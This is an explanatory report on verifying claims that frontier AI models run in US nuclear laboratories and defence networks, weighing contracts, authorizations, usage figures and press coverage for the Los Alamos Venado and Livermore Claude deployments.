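# Verifying claims about frontier AI deployment in nuclear and national security settings

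## What a deployment claim says and what could confirm it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. During 2025 and 2026, the American companies that build them and the agencies that buy them announced that such models were running in nuclear weapons laboratories, on secret military networks and in civil nuclear work. Outsiders can check these announcements only in part, because many of the records that could confirm or refute them are secret or belong to companies with no duty to publish them. The announcements are also hard to interpret because "deployed" has no fixed meaning. It can describe a model covered by a newly signed contract or one that thousands of employees use every day.

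An unsupported claim may still be true, since a laboratory may run a model exactly as its supplier describes without publishing anything about it. But judging such a claim requires knowing what it asserts and which document or witness could confirm it.

### The actors

The AI companies that come up most often are Anthropic (whose model is Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Their models often reach the government through other firms, sometimes more than one. Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services run the models on their own computers, and integrators such as Palantir build them into larger products. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed possible security incidents with an Andesite AI product that used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service.

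The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the 17 national laboratories. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for US nuclear weapons and for three of those laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, has about three million personnel. Its central AI office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the new name follows a presidential order on vocabulary and does not mark a technical milestone. The office oversees the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for command and intelligence work.

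### From signature to use

A deployment usually begins as an agreement, which leaves a press release and a contract record. On 14 July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and the announcement gives no figure for money spent or number of users. It also describes staff who already have access to AI models through Maven and a workspace powered by Ask Sage, but it does not name those models. A hurried reader could easily conclude, without support, that all four companies' models were already running on Maven.

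The next step is authorization. *Security authorization (to operate)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to accept the risk explicitly. The decision is recorded in a signed document supported by a security file, and agencies seldom publish either. It covers a particular system in a particular setting, so approval for unclassified work does not carry over to a secret network. FedRAMP status, impact levels and facility clearances are related approvals, each with a narrower meaning than press releases tend to suggest. An authorization also does not prove that the software is installed on any machine.

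Installation leaves routine records, such as notices to users about a new version or a maintenance window, or a page of instructions. Administrators write these for colleagues who need the system to work, so they have little reason to oversell it. Such a notice is good evidence that the software is installed on a given machine, though it may not show who is allowed to use it.

Then the agency opens the system to staff, announces it and creates accounts. Launch dates slip at this stage. On 16 June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the company's forecast for adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT arrived there on 31 August, after months of security testing. Anyone who read the June forecast as a report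 of a launch would have been wrong for more than two months.

Showing that an agency uses a model is a further step, and the evidence is in the usage log, which the agency or its cloud host keeps. The hardest claim to support is that the model is used for a named task. Suitable evidence would be an audit, a technical paper or at least an official entry that links the model to the task. The Veterans Affairs entry does this fairly well because it lists the model, the product and the task, but it doesn't show how often analysts relied on the output or whether the output was any good.

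The government's own vocabulary is coarser. Most civilian agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases, and *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), has them classify each entry as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. A footnote treats a use as operational if it is "being actively authorized or utilized". Read literally, the "or" lets an agency list as deployed a tool that it has approved but nobody has used. In these inventories, the government reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, but FedScoop notes that the figure mixes plans and pilots with running systems, and roughly 9% of the entries had already ended.

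An entry can also make a deployment seem further along than it is. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had disclosed that it used Claude across the agency for summaries, drafting and decision support. But its inventory listed the same use as being in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency was still taking its first steps with the tool.

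Even a fully documented deployment can end. In September 2026, the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A claim such as "Claude runs on classified networks" needs a date because a source from one month cannot confirm that the deployment continued into the next.

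### Secrecy levels and separate networks

Since 2009, American officials have classified most government secrets under a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009). It sets three levels based on the harm officials would expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

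Nuclear weapons information has its own classification system, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act and which operates outside the presidential order, according to the DOE text in FAS's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the legal category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data the government has declassified or moved to another category. New information that fits the definition is treated as classified from the start, until a DOE official decides otherwise. If a model at a weapons laboratory produced a new design calculation, that output would presumably be treated the same way.

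Restricted Data has the same three levels, with the same names, as other classified information, so "Secret" is ambiguous. A supplier that says its model may handle Secret information has not claimed that it handles nuclear weapons data, but many readers will assume it has. Waiting for declassification does not help much either. Ordinary classified documents normally carry a date on which they become public, but Restricted Data is exempt from automatic release, as the Department of Energy's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010) sets out.

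The government keeps secret information on classified networks, which are approved for that purpose and kept apart from the public internet. The strictest form of separation is an air gap, which the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines as the physical isolation of a system from other systems or networks. The Pentagon has one network for Secret material, SIPR, and another for Top Secret, JWICS. In a September 2026 talk, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, described the department's plan to spread frontier models to both networks, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026).

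Anyone can open an account with the public version of ChatGPT, ask it a question, note which version answers and see when it fails. Outside researchers cannot do this on a classified network because they have no access to the model, and the staff who do have access are not allowed to discuss how they use it. The rule for nuclear information is stricter. Under the eCFR, people with access must not confirm whether suspected Restricted Data in a published article is accurate, so a refusal to comment is not a denial. The company that supplies the model may know little more than the public. If the network has no link to the company's servers, the company learns how much people use its model only when the customer chooses to report it.

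Weapons laboratories also do ordinary office work on unclassified computers, so a model "at Los Alamos" or "at Livermore" could be summarizing meeting notes. Knowing the laboratory therefore tells us very little about which network the model runs on, and even knowing the network tells us little about what the model is used for.

### One sentence, four numbers

Suppose a laboratory announces that it has "deployed" an AI model "to 10,000 staff". Announcements like this are fairly common.

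| Number | What it counts | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Staff who may log in | The list of accounts, or the number of licences in the contract |
| 3,000 | Staff who have logged in at least once | The sign-in log since launch |
| 1,200 | Staff who log in during a typical month | The usage log, counted month by month |
| 200 | Staff who can reach the model on a classified network | That network's own account list |

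The announcement is true, but it describes access, which is the number of people with permission to use the model. Use is the number who act on that permission over a stated period, and here it is 12% of the headline figure. Only 200 people could put secret problems to the model, so reading the announcement as 10,000 weapons scientists doing so would be a much larger error than confusing access with use. The 200 is also a count of access. The table doesn't show how many of them have ever put a secret problem to the model, and the classified network's usage log might show 150 regular users or none.

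An outsider has some chance of confirming the access figure of 10,000, because contracts sometimes state the number of licences. The three smaller numbers are in logs and account lists that the laboratory has no obligation to release. The access figure is the right one for a security officer who worries about what employees might type into the model, but not for judging whether the laboratory depends on the model.

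The Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil show how easily the categories can be confused. Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel "have used" the portal and that about half a million seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day". The first figure counts everyone who has ever tried the portal, but the opening sentence of Harper's article refers to 1.7 million personnel "who use" it, which presents a cumulative total as a count of current users. The half million is closer to actual current use, though Mazol gave no method for it, and "seem" suggests an estimate.

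### Kinds of evidence

People who make statements about deployments have very different reasons to be careful. A sensible default ranking of the evidence, from strongest to weakest, is a sworn statement, an official record, a statement by the customer, a statement by the vendor, a remark by a named official, and the word of an unnamed source. However, a precise, dated number from a named official can be stronger evidence than a vague press office statement from the customer or vendor.

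Court filings come first because people who make sworn statements risk prosecution if they lie. But lawyers draft these filings for one side of a dispute and cover what is needed for the case. The person who signs may know the technical facts only from colleagues.

Official records, such as contracts and inventories, are useful because officials compile them as a routine duty, but they have gaps. The Treasury's 2025 inventory does not mention Claude, although a Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 of the department's engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code. Claude's absence from the inventory therefore did not mean that the Treasury wasn't using it. FedScoop reviewed the disclosures of 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in about half. It called that almost certainly an undercount, partly because an entry may name a cloud host or an integrator instead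 of the model. No public inventory covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems elsewhere, because OMB leaves them out.

The customer knows what runs on its own machines, so its statements are normally better evidence than the vendor's. But agencies like to look modern, and their announcements tend to focus on what a contract will make possible. A claim's credibility also depends on what the speaker gains from it. The Treasury gave its figure of 100 engineers while it was dropping Anthropic on the president's orders and assuring the public that the switch had been easy, so it had no reason to inflate the number and perhaps some reason to understate it. The same figure would be less credible in a launch announcement.

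Vendors know what they have sold and sometimes what they have installed, but they also profit when people believe that the most demanding customers rely on them. When they give launch dates, they are often predicting decisions that somebody else will make, as OpenAI was in June 2026.

A named official who makes a claim at a conference stakes their reputation on it, and reporters can ask them about it again later. But conference speakers tend to round their numbers and don't always distinguish what exists from what they plan.

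Unnamed sources come last because readers cannot judge their knowledge or motives, but sometimes nobody else will talk. In November 2026 a source told Vincent that the Army colonel in charge of the Maven Smart System no longer held the post. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who did, and the office had removed all but its two top officials from its website. The source may well be right, but the Pentagon's silence is not evidence either way. Leaked documents are mixed evidence. FedScoop obtained emails in which the Department of Health and Human Services told staff that it had temporarily disabled Claude. The emails are official records, but the public has only the reporter's word that they are genuine and complete.

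Several sources can make up for one another's weaknesses if they are independent. Suppose a reporter with her own contacts is twice as likely to write "the laboratory uses this model" when this is true as when it is false. Her article then doubles the odds that the claim is true. Ten such reporters who each found out independently would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. If all ten relied on the same press release, their articles together would provide no more evidence than the release itself.

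Many articles about AI contracts only repeat a press release, so ten search results may all rest on one source. A reader can identify these copies by checking whether each article contains something the release does not, such as an interview, a document or a figure from another source. An article with none of these is a copy, even if it appears in a respected newspaper. A joint announcement by a company and an agency isn't independent confirmation either, because both signed the contract and both benefit if it is well received. Independent confirmation has to come from a source that did not copy the claim and does not benefit from it.

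## OpenAI models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs and still spends most of its budget on weapons work. In 2025 it installed an OpenAI model on Venado, one of its supercomputers. The laboratory, NNSA and OpenAI all say publicly that OpenAI's models run there. They have published much less about how many people use the models and for what.

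### The plan of January 2025

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory each announced the plan on 30 January 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised to work with Microsoft and "deploy o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. The o-series was OpenAI's line of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and o1 was the first of them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership to install OpenAI's "latest o-series models". The laboratory did not mention Microsoft, but it disclosed that Venado would move to a classified network, which OpenAI had not mentioned. The two had reached an agreement, but no model had been installed yet.

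OpenAI had political as well as commercial reasons to publicize the deal early. It announced the deal at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*.

OpenAI described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. For this work, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It did not explain who would carry out the review or which uses they would refuse. The laboratory and NNSA did not mention the review when they announced in August that the models were running.

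OpenAI's announcement also included a number that journalists misread. The company wrote that the national laboratories host about 15,000 scientists, which counts staff across all 17 laboratories, although only three were to share Venado. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research* reported, citing OpenAI, that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to the machine. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the 15,000 planned to use the models. OpenAI had claimed neither, but it made the mistake easy because the sentence after the 15,000 figure begins "Under this agreement" and describes the Venado deployment.

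The laboratory's own text can mislead in a similar way. In January it wrote that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications". Venado had no OpenAI model yet, so none of those applications could have run on it. In August the laboratory repeated the sentence but replaced the original examples of energy, new materials and quantum algorithms with "scientific and national security missions". Someone who read only the August version could easily assume that these applications ran on the classified machine. But the laboratories had other AI tools. Since May 2024, for example, Sandia National Laboratories (2025) had offered employees a chat tool for sensitive but unclassified questions.

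### The move to a classified network

Venado was first used for open science. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024) highlighted simulations for materials science and astrophysics. It also mentioned national security, but not a move to a classified network. In the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, associate director Mark Chadwick said that the plan had always been to move Venado to the secure network, and that the move "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast.

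Chadwick's past tense suggests that the move was complete, or nearly so, by early May, but a Vox article gives a later date. For *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), Joshua Keating visited the laboratory and interviewed its staff. He reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a successor to o1. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Keating wrote that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research, and that the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network in August so that they could use it for weapons research.

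If the August date is right, o3 ran on an unclassified machine for about three months, and reports of early enthusiasm for it are about unclassified science. If the move was finished by May, o3 may have been used for secret work almost from the start. Both dates could be correct, since the laboratory might have disconnected Venado from its old network in spring and received permission to load secret data in summer. The date of an authorization would settle the matter, but neither account gives it.

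*Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter dated 11 June, reprints the opening of the January release word for word. Its statement that Venado "will be moved" is therefore evidence only of what the laboratory planned in January, although the newsletter's June date seems to support the later date for the move.

The move cut off several scientific projects that had been running on Venado. Vox gives this as one big reason for two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. In April 2026, Vox reported that both would debut that summer. In July, however, NNSA (2026) announced that a first server with the new processor would arrive in the summer for testing, and that it expected full deployment of the two machines in 2027 and 2028. The announcement did not mention OpenAI, so it is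 not evidence that the company's models will run on either machine.

### Two versions of one press release

On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and NNSA (2025) announced that the models were running on Venado. The two releases share nearly all their sentences and every quotation, and a contractor manages the laboratory for NNSA, so they amount to one source.

The main difference is in the first sentence, where the laboratory wrote that Venado was running "OpenAI's latest o3 reasoning model" and NNSA wrote "OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models". Both can be true, because o3 belongs to the o-series, but somebody evidently chose to change the wording. NNSA may have wanted a phrase that would stay accurate after the next update, or preferred not to identify the exact model on a classified machine. Venado may also have been running more than one model. Vox names o3 too,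 but Keating probably learned this from the laboratory.

The releases do not show that o3 was being used in August 2025 for any of the tasks they name. Laboratory director Thom Mason said that OpenAI's models "are being used for national security applications", which is a claim of current use. But the releases discuss specific topics, such as the aging of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats, in the future tense. These are also plans for Venado as a whole, and much of a supercomputer's work involves no language model. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, listed current tasks, including the analysis of diagnostic data, but as examples of NNSA's AI work in general. She said the OpenAI partnership "will assist" the three laboratories.

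The trade press missed some of these distinctions. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that Venado was already assisting research into plutonium aging. It changed "o-series", the name of a product line, to "a series of OpenAI models". It also tied the work to the nuclear weapons stockpile, which is a reasonable guess about a weapons laboratory that studies plutonium, but neither release mentions the stockpile.

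Mason also described the deployment as the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer like Venado. This doesn't rule out that another company's model had reached a classified network earlier.

Both releases describe the hardware in far more detail than the AI. Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each of which pairs a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor suited to AI, and another 920 superchips without graphics processors. The laboratory ranked it 19th in the world for speed in August 2025, and by the time of the Vox article it was 22nd. These figures show that the laboratory has ample capacity to run a large model, but not how much of that capacity the model receives. If the laboratory reserved only 1% of the Grace Hopper superchips for o3, or about 26, the statement that Venado "is now running" the model would still be true.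 The ranking measures speed on a standard calculation, so it doesn't show whether or how much anyone uses o3.

### How new the "latest" model was

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. If the weights reached Los Alamos in May, the laboratory installed the model about a month later, which is quick for a machine due to move to a classified network. On 7 August, three weeks before the laboratory announced that o3 was running for its weapons scientists, OpenAI released GPT-5, a newer reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users.

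Both releases refer under their headlines to "the latest OpenAI reasoning models", which was out of date on the day they appeared. NNSA's other phrase, "latest o-series reasoning models", was still defensible because GPT-5 was not part of the o-series.

Venado has no connection to the internet, so OpenAI cannot replace the model there overnight, as it can with the public ChatGPT model. Somebody has to carry in new weights, and the laboratory presumably has to test and approve them. Until the next delivery, the model on Venado falls further behind the public one.

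Later documents are vaguer about the model. OpenAI confirmed in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*, published on 18 December 2025, that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, but did not name them.

| Date | Publisher | Name for the model | Stage claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | OpenAI | "o1 or another o-series model" | Agreed |
| 30 January 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory | "latest o-series models" | Agreed |
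| 28 August 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory | "latest o3 reasoning model" | Running and in use |
| 28 August 2025 | NNSA | "latest o-series reasoning models" | Running and in use |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI | "advanced reasoning models" | Deployed |

Los Alamos National Laboratory's August 2026 fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), doesn't name a model either, but it lists "reasoning capabilities" among the things Venado advances. OpenAI's public models had advanced considerably by then. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company was about to release GPT-5.6. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the safeguards for a still newer model. If Venado was still running o3 at that point, its users had a model that the public had first tried more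 than 16 months earlier. The laboratory may well have installed a successor, but the fact sheet and OpenAI's December update don't identify one. It is therefore unsafe to assume that Venado still had a frontier model in 2026, even though o3 was one when it arrived.

### Objections from critics

The critics in the Vox article do not dispute that the models are running. Some object to a planned expansion of the laboratory that includes another supercomputing complex. They argue that federal officials approved the expansion without properly considering its electricity and water use, or the hazardous waste from making plutonium pits, the explosive cores of nuclear weapons. Others point out that the laboratory advertises its other science while much of its budget goes to weapons. Staff respond that the other science is real, and they showed Keating chemists who use AI to design radiation therapies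 for cancer.

Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, told Vox that people think the laboratory is building Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that this is "not what's going on here at all". Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said he and his colleagues don't discuss the probability of an AI catastrophe. Van der Weij, writing on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the Vox article that at least some staff seem unconcerned about catastrophic AI risk.

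Webster's reply addresses the fear of a machine that controls weapons, but not the more ordinary worry that a scientist will rely on a wrong answer from the model and nobody outside the laboratory will find out. The 2025 announcements from the laboratory and the company do not describe how staff check the model's answers. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Project Genesis at LLNL* warns of an "oversight gap" for AI in nuclear weapons work, but it covers a later programme at Livermore.

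### Evidence that staff use the models

Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, gives the most direct testimony. He told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". His job puts him close to the usage logs, but he also has reason to speak well of his own machine, and the article quotes no figures from him. If Venado did not change networks until August, the early demand he describes was for unclassified work.

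Keating saw the computer, but officials did not let him ask the model questions. His article adds valuable detail, especially about the briefcases, but its information about how the model is used comes mostly from the customer's staff, who told him that people type into a chat window on their desktop computers. Vox disclosed that its parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

The article makes two claims that go further than its evidence. The first is that the chatbot "now has access to" some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons, apparently because Venado is on a classified network. But the article also describes a tape library at the laboratory with nuclear data too sensitive for any accessible network, so being on the classified network does not give the model access to everything. The second claim is that the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear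 tests are "now training data" for AI. Four months later, the laboratory's fact sheet listed building frontier-class models from weapons testing data as something that sustained investment would allow. The laboratory may already have trained smaller models on those records, but that is no reason to think that OpenAI's model learned from them.

In autumn 2026, the news page of Los Alamos National Laboratory carried an item on one year of partnership with OpenAI. According to its subheading, the laboratories "report increased use of super intelligence models on Venado". "Super intelligence" is probably the new official term for AI, as in the name of the Pentagon's AI office. The increase is evidence of continued use, but its importance depends on the starting point. The subheading would be accurate whether the number of regular users grew from 20 to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000.

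The 2025 announcements do not say how many people use the models on Venado, how often they use them, what the price was, or whether the models helped produce any scientific result. Vox describes the arrival of the weights but not who has controlled them since, whether the laboratory may retrain the model on its own data, or whether OpenAI can demand the weights back. Microsoft's role is also unclear, because the August releases and OpenAI's December update do not mention the company in connection with Venado.

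The documents firmly support the claim that OpenAI models are installed on Venado and available to staff of the three laboratories. Mason and Grider's statements make it very likely that staff use the models, but there is no strictly independent confirmation because the evidence traces back to the laboratory, NNSA or OpenAI. The documents do not support the claim that staff use the models for a named task. The press most readily mentions plutonium research, which the laboratory has announced only as a plan for Venado.

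## Claude at Livermore and the Genesis Mission agreements

On 9 July 2025, Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was expanding its use of Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's chatbot for large organizations, from a pilot to the entire laboratory. Livermore, in California, designs nuclear weapons, as Los Alamos does. Anthropic said the expansion would make the chatbot available to about 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff, whereas the 2025 announcements about Venado did not give a number of users.

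### A count of everyone who works there

The 10,000 figure measures access. Claude was offered to the entire laboratory, so Anthropic could have taken the figure from Livermore's headcount without knowing whether anybody had logged in. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, from February 2026, also put the workforce at nearly 10,000, although it described them all as scientists and researchers. Axios may have taken its figure from Anthropic, in which case the match would not be independent confirmation.

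Anthropic also called this one of the largest deployments of Claude for Enterprise in the DOE laboratory system. This claim is narrow, since it covers a single product and there are only 17 national laboratories. FedScoop, in *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab*, called it one of the most significant laboratory deployments of AI at the department, a broader claim that also compares it with deployments of every other company's models.

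FedScoop may have been working from different wording, because Anthropic edited its announcement two days later. FedScoop listed climate science among the fields in which teams would use Claude. The current version does not mention climate, and its list of four research areas now includes both "energy" and "energy security". The edit probably replaced climate science with one of these. In a note at the bottom, Anthropic explains only that it updated the text on 11 July with more information from the laboratory. The edit also suggests that Livermore's staff read the announcement closely and did not change the figure of 10,000, which makes it a little more credible as a count of people with access.

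### What Livermore has published about use

In a quotation for the announcement, Greg Herweg, Livermore's chief technology officer, praised what the partnership demonstrates but did not mention how many people used Claude. Anthropic wrote that scientists were already using Claude in fields from materials science to computational biology, but it gave no figure either. The laboratory could probably find the number, because Anthropic lists audit logging among the product's features.

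Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was more cautious in the operations chapter of its annual report for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. It wrote that partnerships with major AI companies were giving staff new tools "for testing and learning". The chapter does not name Claude or any other commercial model, and testing is an earlier stage than Anthropic described when it wrote of researchers "integrating Claude across their operations".

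Anthropic and the laboratory both described an innovation day in March 2025 that about 3,200 employees attended. Anthropic said the employees experienced firsthand how Claude could speed up their research. The laboratory said they explored "AI models", in the plural, through demonstrations and breakout sessions, and that some of them took part online. The 3,200 figure therefore counts people who attended an AI event, some of whom may never have used Claude, so it does not show that 32% of the laboratory uses the product.

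The annual report describes one specific task, in which Livermore's experts were using AI to reason across a 1,400-page safety analysis for the Superblock, the complex where the laboratory handles plutonium and does the work needed to certify pits. This is closer to nuclear weapons than anything in Anthropic's list of uses. However, the report doesn't name the model, and Anthropic lists only broad fields of work for Claude, so the two documents together don't establish that Claude was used for this task. The AI could have been Claude, a competitor's model or something that Livermore built itself.

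The laboratory attributes the saving of about 5,300 staff hours a year at the Superblock, mentioned in the same passage, to a change in operating procedures that it identified in a separate review of risk rules. It also reports returning a million hours to the workforce through process improvements across the site, but doesn't estimate how much of this came from AI, let alone from Claude.

Some people at Livermore very likely used Claude in 2025, given the pilot and the involvement of the laboratory's technology chief. The number of regular users is unknown and could have been 300 or 6,000.

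### "Nuclear deterrence" on an unclassified service

Anthropic put nuclear deterrence first in its list of research that Claude would support, but the evidence points to unclassified work. FedScoop reported that Livermore would eventually have a version of Claude authorized at FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level, once officials had approved it. Scientists could then use Claude on unclassified data that requires such protection. In July 2025, the laboratory was apparently still waiting for permission to put its more sensitive unclassified data into the service.

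A March 2026 court opinion seems to contradict this. Judge Rita Lin wrote that two agencies had granted Claude FedRAMP High authorization in June 2025, a month before FedScoop described it as still to come. A LessWrong user posted the full opinion as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Both accounts could be right if the June decision covered Claude models on a cloud host's servers and Livermore was waiting for a service that Anthropic ran itself. Either way, the authorization was for unclassified data.

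Lin's opinion also describes Claude Gov, a separate group of models for national security customers, which can analyze Top Secret documents. Anthropic's announcement about Livermore concerns Claude for Enterprise and does not mention Claude Gov.

One phrase in the announcement makes it harder to tell whether Claude is used on classified work. Anthropic wrote that Claude would help researchers share insights across teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects". The phrase describes the teams, whose projects need not all involve Claude. A physicist on such a team might work on both a secret warhead calculation and a journal article, but use Claude only for the article.

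The phrase "nuclear deterrence" can be accurate in the same limited way. Livermore is a weapons laboratory, so a tool available to all its staff is also available to the people who maintain the nuclear stockpile. If Claude helps with any of their unclassified work, Anthropic can truthfully say it supports deterrence research. But staff could not lawfully have put warhead designs into an unclassified service, because those designs are Restricted Data. Livermore may have had another model on a classified network, perhaps Claude Gov, but the July announcement is not evidence of one.

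### After the order of 27 February 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use led President Trump to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. He allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War" to phase it out, but it was unclear whether that included DOE. A contractor runs Livermore, so the order would have reached the laboratory through DOE.

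Journalists quickly compiled lists of affected agencies. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* used the government's AI inventories to identify a Claude pilot at DOE's Idaho National Laboratory, where staff were trying the model for coding and other tasks. Axios, drawing on public reports, listed Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its source for Livermore was probably Anthropic's own announcement, by then more than seven months old, so the list is weak evidence that Livermore's staff still had Claude on the day of the order.

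DOE responded through an NNSA spokesperson, who told a trade newsletter by email that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Salem (2026) reported the statement on 6 March in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The wording implies that DOE had contracts to review, but the spokesperson did not name a laboratory or say whether anyone had lost access. The Department of Health and Human Services acted much faster, telling its staff at once that it was disabling Claude.

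On 26 March, Lin issued the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which barred the agencies in the case from enforcing the president's directive or keeping in place any instruction that implemented it. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* lists DOE among these agencies, and DOE posted a copy of the order on its website. The injunction would have covered DOE's review, at least to the extent that the department was conducting it "as directed by President Trump", in the spokesperson's words.

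Lin delayed the order's effect by seven days. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, said it then restored Anthropic's products to their status before 27 February. On 6 April, Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that federal workers were receiving notices that they could use Claude for Government again. The statement and the report are good signs for civilian agencies in general, but neither concerns Livermore, which had bought a different product.

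The injunction allowed agencies to use Claude again but did not require them to. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still lawfully switch to other suppliers, and DOE presumably could too. In its later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". However, the March injunction left a second, broader supply chain risk designation in force, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. A weapons laboratory that works closely with the military might have considered that reason enough to avoid Claude.

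No public source shows whether Livermore's staff still have Claude. The laboratory may have kept the service throughout, suspended it for a few weeks in March or dropped it for good. The contract could also have expired. Anthropic did not publish its length or price.

The most recent evidence from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory itself is its article *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic*, about a training day on 10 July 2026. Nearly 100 students, mentors and staff from Livermore took part. Anthropic had a representative on the industry panel, along with OpenAI, Google and two chipmakers, so DOE was evidently not shunning the company. The only commercial coding tool that the article names a participant using is OpenAI's Codex, and that participant was an intern trying such tools for the first time. Jason Bernstein, the data scientist who led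 the clinic, said that many people hear that AI can solve their problems faster "but they don't know how to accomplish this". He said this a year after Anthropic announced access for the whole laboratory, which suggests that many people had access but did not yet use it regularly. However, this was one man's impression, and he was talking about AI tools in general.

Anthropic's announcement is still online, written in the present tense, with no note about the order or the lawsuit. Companies rarely update old announcements when a contract ends or a customer leaves. Someone who finds the page in late 2026 will read that Livermore "is expanding" its use of Claude, but the page is evidence only for July 2025.

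### The Genesis Mission memoranda

Livermore's contract covered one laboratory, but DOE was preparing to work with AI companies across all its laboratories. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led effort to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Most of the mission's many announcements concern future work.

The first major announcement came on 18 December 2025, when the Department of Energy (DOE) published a list of 24 organizations that had signed memoranda of understanding, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A memorandum of understanding records an intention to cooperate and normally obliges neither party to deliver or buy anything. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signatories either had active projects with the department or had only "expressed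 interest" after a public request for information. In the same release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called the agreements "24 new research partnerships".

FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* reports that Amazon Web Services was already developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory, while Radical AI, a New York start-up, had no active project with DOE. Radical AI's chief executive said the start-up and DOE had gone back and forth to adapt the memorandum to the company's expertise, so the 24 documents are not identical. A company's name on the list is therefore very weak evidence of what it had promised, and no evidence that its model was running anywhere.

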